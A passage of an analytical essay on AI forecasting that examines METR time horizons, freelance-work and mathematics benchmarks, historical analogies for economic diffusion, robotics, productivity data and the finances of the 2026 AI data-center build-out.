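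Making longer tasks is slow and expensive. At $100 an hour, timing three people on one month-long task would cost about $50,000, and some of them might fail. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess how long people would take on its long tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. The test can now measure AI systems on longer tasks, but the human times for the longest ones are still estimates.

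Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o3, which had one of nearly two hours in 2025. That may explain some of the apparent acceleration since 2024. It can't explain the growth since o3, because outside that stretch difficulty does rise almost steadily with the logarithm of human time.

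Companies also train on the skills that METR tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models, so one or two extra successes would have lengthened the horizon noticeably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which OpenAI had openly targeted in training its coding models. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the test's design can't support using the chart as an indicator of AI progress in general. That seems right if people read the chart as a measure of all cognitive work, but METR tells readers not to. The objection about targeted training is weaker as an explanation of the trend, since training a model to do machine learning makes it better at the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

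### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance work in fields such as software, design, architecture and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made the index by collecting 240 projects worth $144,000 in total from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI. An AI agent gets the client's brief and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good.

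When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record then rose to 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% with Opus 4.8 and 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

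Some of the increase comes from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Customers would benefit from that too, so it isn't a reason to discount the score. The automation rate, however, counts a $50 job as much as a $5,000 one. The mean project is worth $600, three times the median, so a few large projects make up much of the total value. An agent could therefore pass many small jobs while earning a smaller share of the money.

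This test can be roughly compared with METR's. On the curve for GPT-5, an agent would complete about 21% of software tasks that take a human 11.5 hours, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects that autumn. A score of 41% on tasks of that length corresponds to a horizon of about seven and a half hours. The leading models in METR's tests passed this point between November 2025, when Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and February 2026. By this measure, AI's progress on freelance work is nine to twelve months behind its progress on METR's software tasks. The estimate treats every project as having the median length and assumes that success falls with length as it did for GPT-5, so the lag could easily be half or double that.

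Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on 59% of the projects. Freelance projects are also easier to delegate than most jobs, because they come with a brief, a price and a deliverable. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, or tell the client that the plan is a mistake.

### The mathematics of 2026

At the start of the year, AI was proving minor conjectures. In May, an OpenAI model disproved one that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős thought that even the best arrangement of n points on a plane gives only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart, but the model showed that far more are possible. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals without hesitation. OpenAI followed with ten more proofs in August. In September, AI solved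 one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a computer checked the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a second Millennium problem, followed in November and has passed independent verification.

METR's scale can't measure these results because it rates tasks by how long they take a skilled human. Nobody can say how long that is for the Riemann hypothesis, which skilled humans had failed to resolve since 1859. Yet the same generation of models can't match a freelancer on most $200 jobs. A single time horizon for "AI" would have to average performance on both kinds of work, so it wouldn't accurately describe either.

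These results also made some recent skepticism out of date within weeks. In August, the Schneier on Security essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* put AI at the level of PhD researchers and nowhere near experienced academic mathematicians, which no longer holds for proving theorems.

Toby Ord's argument has lasted better because it allows that AI could automate proof. His *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, also from August, compares proof with numerical calculation, which filled about half of eminent mathematicians' working lives until machines took it over. Mathematicians carried on with the rest of their work, and Ord expects the same if AI automates proof completely. He thinks the harder work of asking the right questions and opening new fields would remain.

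Ord argues that finding the right questions matters because there are too many possible ones to check. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out if it had to go through them all. Mathematicians somehow go straight to the few that matter. Ord adds that a yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in its answer, so finding the question can be half the work or more.

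The counting argument is sound, but the argument about information proves less than it seems to. A pointless question of the same length contains just as many bits, so the count can't measure how hard it is to find a good one. A language model also doesn't have to go through every statement, because it has learned from a large share of the mathematics that people thought worth writing down. Ord allows that some skill at choosing questions may have been a by-product of that training, and says only that there is very little evidence either way. He explains that the evidence is lacking because nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions. Progress might be slow for the same reason, since without a benchmark developers have no good reward to train on.

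The ability to open a new field is even harder to test. Ord points out that someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but it took people another two thousand years to think of them. Most professional mathematicians never open a field, however, so AI could equal a skilled human without doing so. Asking good questions is a fairer test for AGI, because an ordinary supervisor has to find worthwhile problems for students every year. None of the famous 2026 results tests this, since people had posed the problems long before.

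### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see the same split well beyond mathematics, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The obvious cause is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress has accelerated, but warns that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

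METR's own work supports part of this. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times what OpenAI measured in its own research work and 177 times Google's figure, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of this gap arises because he compares the best model anywhere with the ones those companies use. When he matches the models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold, as mentioned earlier. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark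 trend would predict.

One objection Naam lists is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong, and METR's suite has few tasks like that. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this alone makes the 80% horizon five and a half times shorter. If 19% are impossible, they account for the whole 33-fold gap, and at 20%, no agent could reach 80%. The real share is unknown, so an 80% horizon on everyday work is an unreliable measure of ability. It is a better measure of how far a manager can trust an agent without checking its work, because managers also hand out impossible tasks. Such tasks also explain less about why growth was slow, unless researchers began to hand over more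 of them.

People with shorter timelines reply that AI performance on open-ended work is behind but catching up. Their best evidence is the Remote Labor Index. Human evaluators judge its projects, many of which no program could grade, and the top score still rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. METR found exponential trends in other domains similar to the one in software, though at different levels. OpenAI reports that the agents its researchers use are taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

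If AI's horizons grow as fast in other kinds of work as in software, a shorter horizon only means a delay. Work where the horizon is ten times shorter needs 3.3 more doublings to reach software's current level, which take about 13 months at the recent rate. Even a thousandfold gap would mean a delay of only a little over three years. If the skeptics are right, horizons for open-ended work also grow more slowly, and the gap keeps widening. The Remote Labor Index supports the first view, with scores that have risen over 13 months. OpenAI's internal horizon data support the second, but they cover only four months.

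### Results that would favor one side

On the rough curve used above, the best score on the Remote Labor Index would rise from 41% to nearly 80% by November 2027 if the horizon for freelance work doubles every four months, and to about 65% if it doubles every seven months. A best score still near 50% by then would support the skeptics, particularly if METR's software horizons had kept doubling at their earlier pace.

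OpenAI's internal measure allows a similar check. It stood at 12 minutes in September 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about an hour and a half by September 2027, compared with about 40 minutes if it doubles every seven months. A result below 20 minutes would be hard to reconcile with research automation in 2027, unless OpenAI could show that impossible tasks were lowering the result.

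Two other results would be strong evidence for short timelines because no automatic reward trains models directly to produce them. METR's researchers could start using an evaluation designed by an AI, though they have found none useful so far, or mathematicians could take up a line of questions that an AI posed without prompting. If models keep proving famous conjectures through 2027 and neither happens, Ord's distinction between proving and asking will look more important than it does now.

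## How fast would capable AI change the economy?

Even a model that passes every test of ability won't change a hospital that doesn't use it. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out in slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. That expected growth doesn't seem to be due to any known skill at which radiologists beat AI. So Hinton may have been wrong about the demand for radiologists even if he was roughly right about AI's abilities.

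### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor turned cases like this into a general argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, because a new ability goes through several stages before it affects output much, and something slows it down at each one. Narayanan's slides give examples:

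| Stage | What people do | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that give models new abilities | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products with those methods | AI code editors | Models can do a task, but not reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals and firms start to use the products | People making their own simple apps | Learning takes time, and safety matters |
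| Diffusion | Organizations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalization | Institutions change slowly |

Models can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. If a legal research tool gets each citation right 95% of the time, a brief with 20 citations has only a 36% chance of containing no citation errors, so a lawyer has to check them all. A firm that buys the tool must also teach its lawyers when to trust it. And if the firm bills by the hour, it gains little from finishing in a tenth of the time until it changes how it charges.

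This argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them warmed to the normal-technology view, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these people might have misunderstood it. In a debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan said the world in 2027 would look "more or less like the world in 2025" and then diverge gradually over decades.

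The two have since changed their emphasis. The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. By November 2026, writing with Bommasani, they took recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. They also now treat slow institutions as a problem to work on. People who doubt that AI will quickly cure most diseases often end the discussion by saying that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to go on to ask, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. They also cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as a case where protecting the status quo does harm.

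That seems sensible, but it makes the forecast less definite. If governments can reform clinical trials, the history of other technologies is a weaker guide to the pace of change, which depends partly on whether governments make those reforms.

### Electric motors in factories

Narayanan's slides use the electrification of factories as their historical case. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3% of homes had electric light, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarizes research by the economic historian Paul David. Motors took roughly forty years to supply half of factory power. Manufacturing productivity growth then accelerated by five percentage points in the decade from 1919 to 1929. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*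 (1990), David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of motors.

The delay had a lot to do with buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but left the work as it was. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then put the machines in the order the work required, and a broken belt no longer stopped a whole floor. But this often required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money.

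A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its meetings, approvals and handoffs is doing something like what factories did when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would be halfway through its spread across the economy around 2060. One historical case can't establish that it will, but it shows that a clearly better technology can take a generation to have much economic effect.

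### What happens when AI does nine steps out of ten

Suppose a job has ten required steps that take an hour each. If AI makes nine of them instant, the job still takes an hour. Output per worker rises tenfold and stays there, however much better the AI gets at those nine steps. Economists call the remaining step a weak link. In general, if AI removes a share p of the time a job takes, the job goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast.

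| Steps AI makes instant | Hours per job | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 times |
| 5 | 5 | 2 times |
| 8 | 2 | 5 times |
| 9 | 1 | 10 times |

The gain is much smaller when the last step is long. If a company needs four years to discover a drug and eight years to test it, an AI that discovered drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, a speedup of only 1.5 times.

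People also have to check the AI's work, which adds a step. Dettmers spent two months trying to automate his email. He estimates that he takes a minute to read a message and 30 seconds to reply. An agent can draft the reply, but he still has to read the message to know whether the draft is right. If checking the draft takes 20 seconds, the agent saves him 10 seconds out of 90. Agents saved him much more time on blog posts, which used to take him days and now take about three hours. He talks into a microphone for an hour, an agent works for ten minutes, and he spends about two hours reviewing and editing. An agent that worked instantly would save only another 5%, because his own work takes up nearly all of the three hours.

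The same arithmetic roughly describes a whole economy, if people want goods and services in fixed proportions and workers can change jobs. If AI took over the work of a fifth of all workers, those workers could move into the remaining jobs, and total output would rise by 25%. Over ten years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. If AI took over half of all work in ten years, output would double, which would add about 7 points a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, though not an economic explosion.

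This argument also implies that the largest gains come last, which limits how much it supports the skeptics. In the table, automating the first five steps doubles output, and automating the ninth step alone doubles it again. Small effects from AI that does half of a job are therefore weak evidence about AI that does the whole job, and AGI by definition could do all the cognitive steps.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can. Theahura has yet to hear a reason why it couldn't, and notes that developers can always pay people to record themselves doing whatever is left. This is a good argument about where AI will end up, but not about how fast it will get there. Some weak links also don't depend on ability. Even a very capable AI can't observe a trial patient's five-year survival after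 one year, and where a law requires a doctor's signature, a better model doesn't help until someone changes the law.

### Robots

Many of the remaining weak links are physical. Dettmers expects robots to have little effect on the economy, for two reasons. He writes that robots learn according to scaling laws much like those for language models, but that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. And the tasks worth automating are mostly in factories, which already have specialized machines. Nobody has automated stitching a sleeve to a T-shirt, for instance, but Dettmers doubts that doing so would matter much economically. He also says he doesn't need a robot to unload his dishwasher, because the job takes him two minutes.

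The second reason is weaker. Tens of millions of people sew clothes for a living, largely because machines can't. A robot wouldn't be worth having just to save two minutes at the dishwasher, but it might do many of a household's chores, which together can easily take an hour or two a day.

The cost of data is a more serious problem. The California robot maker Figure, which trains its models on recordings of people rather than robots, published relevant results in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without the recordings completed 9%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and reports that performance improved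 predictably as the company added recordings.

Under the strict rules described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. But the robots had already practiced these three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new kinds of work. Figure also ran the test itself. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the field say the model doesn't generalize at all.

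Figure's collection of recordings grows by about 35 minutes every second, 腾讯科技 reports, as much as 2,100 people would produce by recording around the clock. If each hour cost $10 (an invented price), a year of recordings would cost about $184 million. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training the model. At anything near that price, a well-funded company can afford the data, and Dettmers's claim looks too strong. It could still hold for skills that depend on touch and force, which video doesn't capture well.

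A robot that succeeds 56% of the time isn't much use in a home, because someone has to stay and watch it. Figure's robot is also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person can do that in about a minute, so the robot would have to become around five times faster to meet Erdil's prediction that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. A speedup that large is plausible within a year. Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040, so he evidently expects it to come long after robots can fold laundry.

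Sales figures for humanoid robots also need careful interpretation. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter, up 347% on a year earlier. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, the research firm Counterpoint counts more than 38,000 so far this year and attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an industry founder's estimate that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids last year and that only a few thousand are really working. Most of the others provide entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had $174,362 in revenue.

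Industrial robots are a much larger business than humanoids. More than five million of them now work in factories, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). That supports Dettmers's view that specialized machines suit factories better. At the third quarter's rate, manufacturers would ship about 66,000 humanoids a year. Reaching 10 million a year would take a little over three years if shipments kept growing 347% a year, and about seven if they doubled each year.

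Safety rules could slow this down further. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks won't stand within three feet of a humanoid, because it can fall and its motors are powerful enough to hurt someone. Regulations generally keep people away from robots in industrial settings, so humanoids need new rules and better balance to work beside people.

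Informed people disagree widely about how soon AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died, which would require robots that can mine, build and repair. In Cotra and Timothy B. Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks such self-sufficiency is nearly imminent, while Lee, a journalist, thinks it might never happen.

### What the economic data show so far

If AI were already transforming the American economy, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4% on December 8. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947. So growth has recovered from a weak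 period to about its long-run average, and the recovery began three years before ChatGPT.

In the third quarter alone, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Single quarters are noisy, but a year at that pace would be hard to explain without AI. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Machines taking over work might cause such a fall, but the share had already been falling for years. In manufacturing, where robots should matter most, productivity fell by 0.1% over the year.

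AI could be helping a lot without showing up in these figures. Narayanan's slides cite an early finding that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which effectively assumes that AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours. A gain at the low end would be invisible in national data, and even one at the high end, though important, would be easy to confuse with the effects of other changes in the economy.

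#### Companies

PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026) asked 4,454 chief executives what AI had done for their companies over the previous year. Of these, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs, 32% reported one or the other, and 12% reported both. PwC collected the answers in the autumn of 2025, before any of this year's models came out, and chief executives may not know whether AI or something else changed their costs. The survey fits the electric-motor story fairly well, since many companies had bought the technology and fewer had changed how they worked.

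#### Software developers

Skeptics still cite a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The result was sound for those people and tools, but it is now out of date. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR also considered them unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they thought it would help most. Since then, Kwa has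 estimated that coding agents more than double what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Self-reports still call for caution, because people who misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down in 2025 may misjudge the size of the effect now.

#### Young workers

Companies may reorganize by hiring fewer beginners well before they lay anyone off, so economists have looked closely at young workers. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. In August 2026 they reported that these young workers' employment was 19% below that of their peers. The newer paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they don't think AI is removing jobs across the economy.

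Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment has not discernibly fallen. Head Topics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

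The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about the others. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, so exposed jobs could have declined for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, the gap in the Stanford data has grown while those shocks have receded. AI has probably begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some occupations, but that is far from transforming the economy.

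### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

An AI agent can do some of the work of its own adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. The agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old databases, draft new procedures, and teach employees to use it. If most of the delay in adopting AI comes from such work, better AI will shorten the delay.

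The weak-link arithmetic also limits how fast organizations can adopt AI. Suppose a hospital needs five years to adopt an AI system, three for technical work and training and two for negotiating with regulators, insurers and staff. An AI that did the technical work and training instantly would cut the wait to two years. Adoption would be 2.5 times as fast, but it would still take much longer than the months in which models now improve. New companies can skip some of the negotiating because they have no old process to replace. If they take customers from slower rivals, the economy can change even where established firms don't.

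People have also adopted AI far faster than they adopted electric light. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users for the company's products, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Users needed only a phone or computer they already had, whereas electric light required wiring a house. User counts are good evidence that AI reaches people quickly but poor evidence that it has changed their work, because a user who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as one who hands over half a job.

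Individuals are adopting AI decades faster than they adopted electricity. But there is still little evidence that organizations have changed, and David attributes electricity's large productivity gains to organizational change. A forecast that AI will take as long as electricity did looks too slow, perhaps by a lot, but "over decades" could still be right for hospitals, courts and construction.

### Could AGI come before the economy changes?

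An AI company can use its own models for research with few of the usual delays, because its employees understand the tools, the work is already digital, and no regulator has to approve a new way of testing a training method. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that overlaps with months when American productivity grew at an ordinary 2.4%. Progress inside a laboratory can therefore speed up a great deal before any effect appears in national statistics.

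Narayanan answers in his slides that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows the development of better AI. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies had to test them on real roads to discover what could go wrong, but couldn't do so widely until the cars were safe enough. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, treats this as the main contrast with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect progress to come from a long exchange between research and practical use.

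Slow adoption could delay some AI skills more than others. An AI company can practice AI research in-house because it is both the developer and the user, but it can't learn to run a hospital that way. If AGI must match skilled humans at every cognitive task, slow adoption could delay the last few skills by years, unless AI that is very good at research finds ways to learn from much less experience. The delay would be much shorter for a system that is superhuman only at AI research.

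The invented forecaster from the start gave all three claims together a 14% chance, based on a 35% chance of early superintelligence and a 40% chance of rapid transformation once it exists. If the evidence on adoption persuades them to lower the 40% to 10%, the chance of all three falls to 3.5%, but the chance of early superintelligence is still 35%. They should lower that too if they accept Narayanan's point about learning by doing, though probably by much less. Slow adoption is therefore stronger evidence against a fast transformation than against early AGI. It could also delay AGI if companies and households spend too little on AI to finance the next generation of chips.

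## Is the AI build-out a financial bubble?

People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI companies' shares cost too much, that the companies are building more data centers than customers will pay for, or that the construction depends on fragile borrowing. Any of these can happen without the other two. If investors price a company's shares for tenfold growth and it grows only fivefold, they lose money even if the company has no debt and a paying customer for every chip. A rich company can build too much with its own cash, and then its profits fall but nobody defaults. A company with full data centers and cheap shares can still go bankrupt if it paid for ten-year assets with two-year loans and lenders refuse to renew the loans.

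As of December 2026, there is strong evidence of fragile borrowing at a few companies and little evidence of idle data centers. Whether the shares are overpriced depends mostly on whether AI companies earn the revenue they have forecast.

### How much companies are spending

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That makes about $740 billion, up from the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for the same four companies in 2025. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all four companies run services that would need new servers anyway.

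Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October. The total includes some items unrelated to AI and leases that run for up to 30 years, so comparing it with one year's revenue is misleading.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reached a similar total in November for a slightly different group. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies have $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. The two totals cover many of the same promises, so they shouldn't be added together. The seven companies' ordinary debt was much smaller, a little over $800 billion in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

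### What $740 billion has to earn

Suppose the four companies write off the $740 billion evenly over five years, at $148 billion a year, and want a 10% yearly return on it, another $74 billion. They would need $222 billion a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. If those costs take half of revenue, the companies would need $444 billion of revenue a year for five years to cover their 2026 spending alone.

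The answer depends a lot on how long the equipment stays useful:

| Useful life | Yearly write-off | Revenue needed per year | Revenue needed if the 10% applies only to money not yet earned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $247 billion | $641 billion | $595 billion |
| 5 years | $148 billion | $444 billion | $390 billion |
| 8 years | $93 billion | $333 billion | $277 billion |

The last column is calculated like a mortgage, with interest charged only on the balance still owed. This method is fairer to the companies and lowers the target by about $50 billion.

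Parts of a data center also last longer than the chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data center's cost. If the gear lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, the $444 billion drops to about $400 billion. If a fifth of the spending isn't for AI (an invented share), AI has to bring in about $320 billion of that.

Falling prices could raise the target again. Chip buyers get about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so owners of older chips can't keep charging the same rent unless computing power stays scarce. If rents fell by a third every year, the 2026 equipment would have to earn about $690 billion in its first year to make up for earning only about $140 billion in its fifth. Writing the equipment off over five years is therefore reasonable if computing power stays scarce, but rather optimistic if there is a glut.

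### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and Anthropic had $17 billion. At that pace, the two companies would bring in about $108 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the $444 billion. Total AI revenue is higher, because other companies sell AI too and Google and Meta use it to sell advertising. Nobody outside the companies knows how much higher.

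The two companies' combined revenue would pass $444 billion in about 15 months if it tripled every year, or in about two years if it doubled every year. But the revenue required would also rise as spending continued. On the five-year assumptions, each dollar of capital spending needs 60 cents of revenue a year. If the four companies kept spending $740 billion annually, they would eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use and need $2.2 trillion in revenue a year to pay for it.

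OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, on revenue of $35 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information and the Financial Times. Customers therefore cover only about 44% of its spending, and investors and lenders have to provide the rest. The shortfall is about 80% larger than OpenAI had forecast. For 2027, it expects revenue of about $105 billion and a shortfall of $40 billion.

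There are good reasons to be cautious about that revenue forecast. In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the third-quarter operating loss at more than $10.9 billion, while the Financial Times figure in Dina's report is $13.5 billion. The larger figure includes the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which probably explains the gap.

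A company's headline loss can be much larger than its operating loss. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports only the gap between the company's revenue and its $34 billion of spending. The other $17.5 billion came from items outside its ordinary operations.

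The difference is far greater at Anthropic. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but an operating loss of only $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as investors came to think Anthropic was worth more, and under accounting rules that increase counts as a loss for the company. If a lender put in $1 billion through such a note and can now exchange it for shares worth $3 billion, the company must record a loss of $2 billion, although it hasn't paid anyone.

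Tully reports that Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of the year, with $3.93 billion coming in from operations and $482 million going to capital spending. After an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. But that loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If it continued, growth of 47% a quarter would still increase revenue more than fourfold in a year.

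#### Bills that don't depend on sales

Anthropic's future bills are a bigger concern than its current losses. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and another $377.7 billion by the end of 2030, which averages about $116 billion a year over the second period. In the second quarter, Anthropic brought in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio while paying $116 billion a year, it would need about $240 billion in annual revenue, three and a half times its third-quarter pace.

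By Tully's figures, 70% of a $630 billion group of these contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, which would put heavy pressure on margins if demand slowed. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks shareholders could bear even a bad outcome. According to MarketWatch, he would cut his estimate of Anthropic's value from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. That cut of about a tenth seems small for a company committed to paying for computers it couldn't fully use.

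### Suppliers who finance their customers

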